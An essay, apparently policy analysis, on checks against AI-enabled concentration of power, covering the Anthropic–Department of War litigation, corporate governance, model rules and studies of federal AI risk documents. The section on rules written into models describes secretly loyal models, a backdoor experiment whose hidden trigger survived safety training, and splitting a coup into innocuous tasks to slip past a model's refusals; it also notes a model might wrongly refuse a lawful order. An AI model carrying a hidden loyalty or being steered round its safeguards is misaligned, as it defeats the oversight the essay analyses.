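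In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it supported all lawful national security uses of AI with two exceptions, involving autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department of War that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. In March, Anthropic added that operational decisions are the military's job and that its exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas".

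On the undisputed evidence before the California court, Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see what the Department asked Claude, or change a model it had already delivered. Hegseth's word "veto" would be fair if the military had to phone Anthropic during an operation, but this evidence suggests it did not.

The government has designated Anthropic under two statutes, and courts have so far set aside one designation and upheld the other. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation made under a law that concerns sabotage by an "adversary". It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).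 The majority read the 2018 law behind that designation to cover "any person" who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law applied to deception and sabotage, not to a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

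### Whether a contract is a legitimate check

Hegseth had a point about elections, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A company that forbids the use of its AI for mass surveillance this year could forbid its use in a particular war next year. If the military had no other supplier, Anthropic would in effect be setting defence policy through its terms, without having been elected.

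In February 2026 the military had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that they had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The Department could therefore question Anthropic's terms, reject them and replace the company, which makes the company's power fairly accountable. But the Department's ability to switch suppliers also makes the contract a weak check on the Department, since the public is protected only if every capable supplier insists on the same terms. If there were four suppliers and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of insisting on those terms, all four would do so only about 6 per cent of the time.

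The phrase "all lawful uses" permits anything that Congress has not prohibited. Congress has not stopped agencies from buying bulk data, so Anthropic's contract restricted something that the law did not. A statute would be a better limit, because it would bind every supplier and agency, and voters could change it by electing a different Congress. Until there is one, a contract term seems a legitimate stopgap as long as the customer can switch to another supplier. It would be much harder to defend if one company's model became so much better than the rest that the military could not fight without it.

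The government's response could also deter other AI suppliers from refusing its demands. The California court accepted that the Department could choose any supplier it liked, but Hegseth's announcement went well beyond switching suppliers. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for how AI could concentrate power. If suppliers conclude that refusing is too expensive, a government that wanted to misuse AI would meet less resistance.

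### Competitors, employees and auditors

Competition law has long been a check on powerful companies. American law forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals, but allows it to win one by having a better product. A company that automated its research and got years ahead of every competitor might therefore break no rule. Enforcement is also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. An AI company that was three months ahead when such a case began could be too far ahead to catch by the end.

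More competition can make AI safer or less safe. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that one developer may notice a problem that another has missed, and that a mistake matters less if the company making it is one of many. But competition can push developers to spend less on safety, and regulators find it harder to watch dozens of companies than three. Some officials prefer a few "national champions" that can keep up with China.

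Employees can often see misconduct long before a competitor or regulator does. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. Suppose one of these employees discovers that the chief executive is training a model to be secretly loyal to the company. If the model is meant for a bloodless takeover, the report may not concern a catastrophic risk. Older California law protects employees who report crimes, but it is unclear whether building a secretly loyal model is a crime before anyone uses it.

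Audits have the same gap, because the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both focus on catastrophic risk. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* comes closer to the problem by proposing to monitor how people inside a company use its AI and to restrict access to "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction because the developer has not trained them to refuse. An auditor could check whether one executive had secretly used 50,000 copies of such a model for a month, but no statute requires this.

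80,000 Hours also recommends sharing powerful AI among several groups, while warning that wide access has risks. Courts, legislators and journalists could use a model to detect abuses by the company that made it. This work would not require a model that can write cyberattacks, so giving them access is easier to defend than a general release. But the company would still control the service and could withdraw critics' access.

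### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Amodei thinks AI companies need more separation of power than other businesses. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission. According to Fortune, the company disclosed in its filing to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 that the trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The trustees therefore have less reason than ordinary directors to release a dangerous model for the sake of the share price.

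However, the seven co-founders' holding company owns a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but this would not reduce their votes. The pledge weakens their profit motive, but it also means they would lose less money if they ran the company badly. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

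If the chief executive tried to use Anthropic's models to seize power, the directors the trust had chosen could dismiss him, provided they found out. Founders with 50.1 per cent of the votes could not simply replace those directors. Most companies lack this check. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. If an amendment needed only an ordinary shareholder vote, the founders could pass it alone.

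The formal right to dismiss someone may also have little effect in practice. OpenAI's non-profit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Trustees at any AI company would face the same difficulty if its employees and investors sided with the chief executive.

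It is also unclear who could correct the trustees. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that trustees would elect their own successors. This protects them from pressure by shareholders and politicians, but gives the public no vote. Although the structure separates power inside the company reasonably well, it does not make the company answerable to outsiders affected by its models.

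### Rules written into models

Developers can also train a model to refuse to take part in a coup. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should think and behave, and contains a few absolute prohibitions. One forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is similar to the argument about AI-enabled coups, in that Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that can refuse.

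Under the constitution, Claude should judge whether less extreme attempts to gain power are legitimate. It should consider whether the process is fair or involves fraud or coercion, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold the person to account, and whether the plan is open or secret. By these criteria, a candidate's request for help with a campaign speech is clearly legitimate, but a minister's request for a secret plan to postpone the election is not.

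OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, addresses the problem mainly through company commitments. In the versions published in late 2025, OpenAI commits to not letting its models be used for mass surveillance, persecution or eroding participation in civic life. These uses include much of what a dictator would need, but the Model Spec describes a seizure of power less directly than Anthropic's rule does.

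A model told not to help with an illegal seizure of power can apply that rule only to what it sees. Suppose a general divides a coup into 1,000 tasks that each look ordinary, such as writing a duty roster, mapping television stations and drafting a speech about restoring order. Suspicious officers might share what they know with each other, but the copies of the model doing these tasks may never do so. A model might also refuse to help with a lawful emergency order because it can't check whether the legislature has approved it.

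Anyone can read a company's published rules and test whether its public model follows them, but it is much harder to verify how the company trained that model or what its internal and government versions will do. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and says that specialised models may not fully fit it. The Department of War and cloud providers test each version of Claude before the military uses it, but they do not report to the public.

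Even thorough tests can miss a secret loyalty. 80,000 Hours cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until they encountered a hidden trigger. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. If a trigger appears by chance in one prompt out of a billion, a tester who tries a million random prompts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. Reliable inspection would require access to the model and its training records, and better methods than researchers now have.

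The appeals court's ruling adds a legal problem for rules of this kind. The majority argued that although Anthropic cannot alter a delivered model, it shapes each new version through training, and the Department will need new versions. If motive is irrelevant and a supplier's control over its product's behavior can be a security risk, a Secretary could argue that a model trained to refuse unlawful orders is also a security risk. The court did not decide that question, but a company that sells to the military now has a reason to leave such rules out, and no American statute requires it to include them.

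| Check | Abuse it should prevent | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch for autonomous weapons | An army that obeys unlawful orders | Proposal |
| Ban on autonomous weapons at home | Armed drones against protesters | Proposal, though older law restricts federal troops |
| International rules on autonomous weapons | Uncontrolled use in war | Governments have agreed to draft them |
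| Ban on buying bulk data | Mass surveillance without warrants | Proposal |
| Right to equally capable AI advice | Unfair cases against citizens | Proposal |
| Competition law | Monopoly gained by excluding rivals | Law |
| Whistleblower protection | Silencing employees | Law in California, for a narrow set of reports |
| Outside audits of internal use | Secret misuse by executives | Proposal, except for audits about catastrophic risk |
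| Independent trustees | Executives who put profit or power first | Voluntary |
| Rules written into models | AI that helps with a coup | Voluntary |

### Who gains from each check

Curl and Rozenshtein ask of any rule whether it would spread or concentrate control, and the same question applies to checks on power. An off switch gives judges some control over an army, an inspector who looks for secret loyalties learns how to hide one, and officials who can punish a monopolist can also choose not to punish a friend. Enforcement often requires more central power, while wider access to models spreads power but makes the rules harder to enforce. The effect can also differ between parts of the industry. If a few companies make all the advanced chips, a government can easily control who gets them, but everyone depends on those companies.

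In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) offer a framework for judging where power should go, which they call power-sharing liberalism. It starts from the claim that technology should help people flourish, which requires that people can direct their own lives. To do that, they need negative liberties, such as privacy and freedom from violence, and positive liberties, such as voting, standing for office and otherwise helping to make the rules they live under. They also need enough economic power to use these liberties. Allen and colleagues argue that existing protections against AI focus on the negative liberties.

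This criticism mostly applies to Amodei's proposals. They would stop the government from watching or shooting people and help people defend themselves against it, but they would not give people more say in how the government uses AI. Anthropic's trust does not give the public a say either, since nobody outside the company elects the trustees. A company that was serious about sharing power might let employees, users or the public choose some of its directors. Large German companies already let employees elect up to half of their supervisory boards.

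It is hard to decide who should have those seats. Employees with valuable shares may want a quick release, and users may want fewer safeguards. The people whose jobs the model replaces are probably neither employees nor users. Allen and colleagues want workers to share power with the owners of capital, and want technology that extends what people can do instead of replacing them. That would be easiest to achieve while companies still need workers, because workers can then bargain by threatening to strike.

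## Which risks the documents cover and whether catastrophe crowds out the rest

Most checks on concentrated power are still proposals, and official documents about AI seldom mention the danger. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 US federal documents and found 21 that mention concentrated power and 184 that mention loss of privacy. Counts like these show which risks legislators and officials have focused on. They are weaker evidence of what the law covers, and weaker still of whether talk of catastrophe has pushed other harms aside, as some critics believe.

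### How a language model scored the documents

The counts come from a larger project by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET at Georgetown University. By April 2026 the project covered more than 1,000 documents from CSET's AGORA database, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). A language model scored the documents.

The list of risks came from earlier work at MIT, where Slattery and colleagues sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into 24 types. Discrimination, loss of privacy, weapons and cyberattacks, and "power centralization" are separate types. For each type, a document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned it briefly, and 3 if it described specific measures, usually in a paragraph or more. The document had to address the risk itself, so a law that created an AI office would not count as covering "governance failure" unless it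 described how such an office might fail.

CSET explains that the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small test for a job of this size. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation study is still under way and that people spot-check the results in the meantime.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the risks covered in the most documents are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five covered in the fewest are the welfare of AI systems, interactions between several AI agents, the devaluation of human work, centralization of power and environmental harm.

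The high ranking of "governance failure" is unreliable because, according to a note on an older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model misinterpreted the term. The model also tended to mark risks as covered when they were not in documents that contained a lot of language about governance. This error inflates the counts, so it probably doesn't explain why so few documents mention concentrated power, but it may exaggerate the gap between that risk and the others.

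Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal, so the ranking is weak evidence about Europe or China. The EU's Code of Practice and the OECD's list of priority risks both cover concentration of power, but they would hardly change a total dominated by bills in Congress.

The MIT researchers suggest that coverage may depend on how long policymakers have discussed a risk, whether legal or technical tools for it exist, and how closely it resembles problems regulators already handle. Computer security rates high on all three. An agency can require a company to hire people to attack its systems and then fix the flaws they find, but there is no similar test for whether the company has too much power. Hung and colleagues add that questions about who should benefit from AI are matters of values, on which the many people affected rarely agree.

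The list of risks also lowers the count for concentrated power, because it makes mass surveillance, censorship and propaganda a separate type, which 130 of the 684 federal documents mention. The model would probably count a bill to stop the government from tracking protesters under that type, even though the bill would limit government power. "Power centralization" mostly describes a few groups gaining wealth and control of AI, and it includes the unfair distribution of benefits. The low count is therefore better evidence that the documents rarely cover powerful companies than that they rarely cover powerful governments.

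### The federal counts

Hung and colleagues limited their study to federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They measured breadth, the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those mentions that scored 3, meaning the document describes specific measures.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with specific measures | Depth |
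|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 or 160 | 16.4% or 23.4% | 48 or 62 | 42.9% or 38.8% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |

There are two figures for weapons because the study's appendix seems to swap two descriptions. The description of weapons and cyberattacks appears under the label for fraud, and the description of fraud appears under the label for weapons. The count for weapons is 112 documents if the label is right and 160 if the description is right. The numbering in MIT's original list matches the description, but the study's main text uses 112. With either figure, more documents mention weapons than discrimination, but fewer than mention privacy.

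Privacy comes up more than twice as often as discrimination, but documents that mention discrimination are more likely to propose specific measures. The numbers of documents that propose them are therefore fairly close, at 48 for privacy and 37 for discrimination. No risk has a depth above 50 per cent, so most federal documents that mention a risk give it only a few sentences.

Judging by the table, catastrophe has not taken over federal policy. Many documents cover dangerous capabilities and weapons, but many also cover privacy. The risk type closest to loss of control, AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, appears in only 38 documents, fewer than half as many as discrimination does.

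### Why a low count does not prove a gap in the law

AGORA mostly leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it. For example, American employers may not reject women because of their sex, whether or not they use software to decide, but AGORA would not count a general ban on discrimination. It would also not count competition law, one of the main existing checks on powerful companies.

A sector can be heavily regulated even if few AI documents mention it. Experts in a separate MIT survey rated finance and insurance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet the sector appears in under 30 per cent of the federal documents on any group of risks. But banks already have to obey many rules that never mention AI. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this, but think general rules may miss some problems, such as decisions that nobody can explain.

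The study also gives every document the same weight. A major executive order counts no more than a section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up a research fellowship and names machine learning as a possible topic. Bills count whether or not they pass. If 50 members of Congress had each introduced a bill on concentrated power and all 50 had failed, the breadth for that risk would have risen from 3 per cent to almost 10 per cent without any change in the law.

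Finding a gap in the law requires reading the law itself. There seems to be a gap on concentrated power, since no American statute requires anyone to check a model for secret loyalties. The database count is more likely to be misleading for discrimination, because so much of the relevant law is older than the database.

### What 272 experts feared

The survey of experts covers the same 24 risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 people from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, as did the smaller RAND study of policy measures.

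For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before and once assuming that they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is hard to count, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". With no new measures, the experts on average put the chance of such an outcome at 18 per cent for power centralization, 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic measures, the chance fell to 11 per cent for power centralization and 12 per cent for each of the other two. When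 all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

The experts were nearly as worried about concentrated power as about weapons, but federal documents mention weapons at least five times as often as concentrated power. The documents' priorities may still be right, since a legislature may reasonably start with the dangers it knows how to reduce. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work.

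The survey's threshold for catastrophe is much higher than the one in California's SB 53. Its figure of a million deaths is about 20,000 times the law's 50 casualties, and its $100 billion is 100 times the law's figure for property damage. An incident that killed 60 people could be a catastrophe under SB 53 but only "substantial" in the survey, the middle of its five levels. But the survey also counts kinds of harm that SB 53 leaves out. It has no list of causes and does not require a single incident. A bloodless takeover of one country would be "severe", the second-highest level, and a permanent, worldwide one would be catastrophic.

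The financial threshold for catastrophe, $100 billion, was much easier to reach than the one for deaths. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss could count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another wrote that AI scams already exceeded the "catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", but the threshold was five times higher, so at least one participant seems to have had the wrong scale in mind. A loss of $50 billion belonged to no level, because "severe" stopped at $10 billion and "catastrophic" started at $100 billion.

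These problems matter most for power centralization, which experts may have understood quite differently. One justified a rating by describing how large AI companies might put start-ups out of business and leave their investors with nothing. Others probably had dictatorship in mind. The 18 per cent therefore can't be read as the chance that a few people take over the world. The 95 per cent confidence interval is also wide, about 12 to 25 per cent, and overlaps with the one for dangerous capabilities, so it's uncertain which of the two ranks higher.

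The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such participants may be more worried than other experts. In earlier studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

### Documents that mention a risk but require little

A country's AI policy documents can mention every risk without requiring anything of the companies that create them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines individual provisions rather than whole documents. Its sample includes the EU and other jurisdictions, such as Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, that influence how people use AI but have no frontier model developer. The August draft covers systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and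 serious incident reporting.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every public body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds. A government that discovers a foreign model helps people make weapons might therefore be able to do little more than publish the result.

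Prohibitions in these jurisdictions concern what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system is able to do. This works for harm to individuals, since a court can punish a person who makes an intimate deepfake, but it works badly for catastrophic risk, because the authorities mostly have to wait until someone misuses the model. Many cases of harm to individuals also go unaddressed. Schwab and colleagues found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report, a gap that other researchers had already found in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Authorities in much of the world could therefore fail to notice that the 600 separate deaths in the earlier example form a pattern.

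Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 well-known laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks. Each document got 0 for not mentioning a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Risks to the economy had the lowest average, at 0.30, and the group that covers alignment and control had the highest, at 1.04.

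Company policies scored higher than the AI Act on some technical dangers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, scored 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the Act. But on economic risks Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's scored zero. Franklin argues that companies address the dangers that could stop them from selling their products and neglect those they contribute to, such as market concentration. This is plausible, although a policy written to prevent catastrophes would probably contain little about jobs even if the company had no such motive.

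One person scored these instruments, which were chosen partly for their prominence. The average is also easy to misread. A law that dealt perfectly with one of the 29 risks and ignored the rest would average only 0.10, and 29 such laws, each addressing a different risk, would cover every risk and still average 0.10. The pattern across risks is more useful than the average, and it broadly agrees with the MIT count.

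### The case that catastrophe is a distraction

In 2023 the journal *Nature* told people in an editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Britain's House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from near-term problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords listed cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation among these problems, but did not rule out catastrophe.

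The critics mainly argue that attention is limited. A minister who spends the week on the risk of extinction has less time for a benefit system that is already refusing valid claims. Critics also say that talk of catastrophe suits technology companies. A company that warns about a future superintelligence can seem both powerful and responsible, while fewer people ask about the product it sells now. The article on the Global Digital Compact also argues that people in rich countries can worry about a future disaster while ignoring those who already suffer, for example from online misinformation in Kenya.

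The later versions of both the International AI Safety Report and the EU's code devote less space to discrimination, which supports the critics who say catastrophe crowds out other risks. But California's law on catastrophic risk and its law on companion chatbots took effect on the same day, which is evidence against that claim. The question remains unsettled because nobody knows how many laws on discrimination would have passed if nobody had talked about extinction.

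The usual reply is that the dangers have common causes. Suppose a developer cuts its tests from eight weeks to two because a rival is about to release a model. It may fail to notice that its model gives useful advice on pathogens and encourages suicidal users to harm themselves. A law that required enough time for testing would help with both problems. The experts in the Delphi survey rated this kind of competition among the most severe risks. The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the argument more generally, but admits that some people use one worry to dismiss another.

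The reply is right that different harms can share a cause, but addressing one harm helps with the others only if legislators choose a remedy that covers them all. SB 53's whistleblower clause, for example, may not help an employee who finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm, though it could easily have covered such reports. The definition of catastrophe can therefore exclude other harms even when they come from the same problem inside the company.

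### Testing the claim on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Participants read five news items on one topic, either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. To keep the writing style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*.

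Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Participants in later experiments also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. In the third and largest experiment, people in every group thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They expected both kinds of harm to matter about equally if they happened.

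In the first experiment, the items about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for present harms also rose, by 0.18 points, though they should have fallen if catastrophe were a distraction. In the third experiment, the rise in ratings for present harms was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

One result gave the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, with a P value of 0.051 against a limit of 0.05. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 27 hypotheses in that experiment, and without it, one or two would be expected to look true even if all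 27 were false. In the third experiment, the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance.

This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. The participants came from an online panel and answered in 2024, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the arguments over Mythos. They could also rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, whereas a committee with 20 days for hearings has to divide those days between the two.

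The experiments did not test legislators, so they cannot show how legislators behave. A senator hears from lobbyists, donors and party leaders as well as voters, and could neglect discrimination even if the public cared about it as much as ever. A better test would track whether committee hearings and bills on present harms became rarer over time as those on catastrophe became more common. The federal counts cannot show this because they combine six years into one total.

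Campaigners who fear catastrophe may struggle to keep the public's attention on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find little in the warnings that relates to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.
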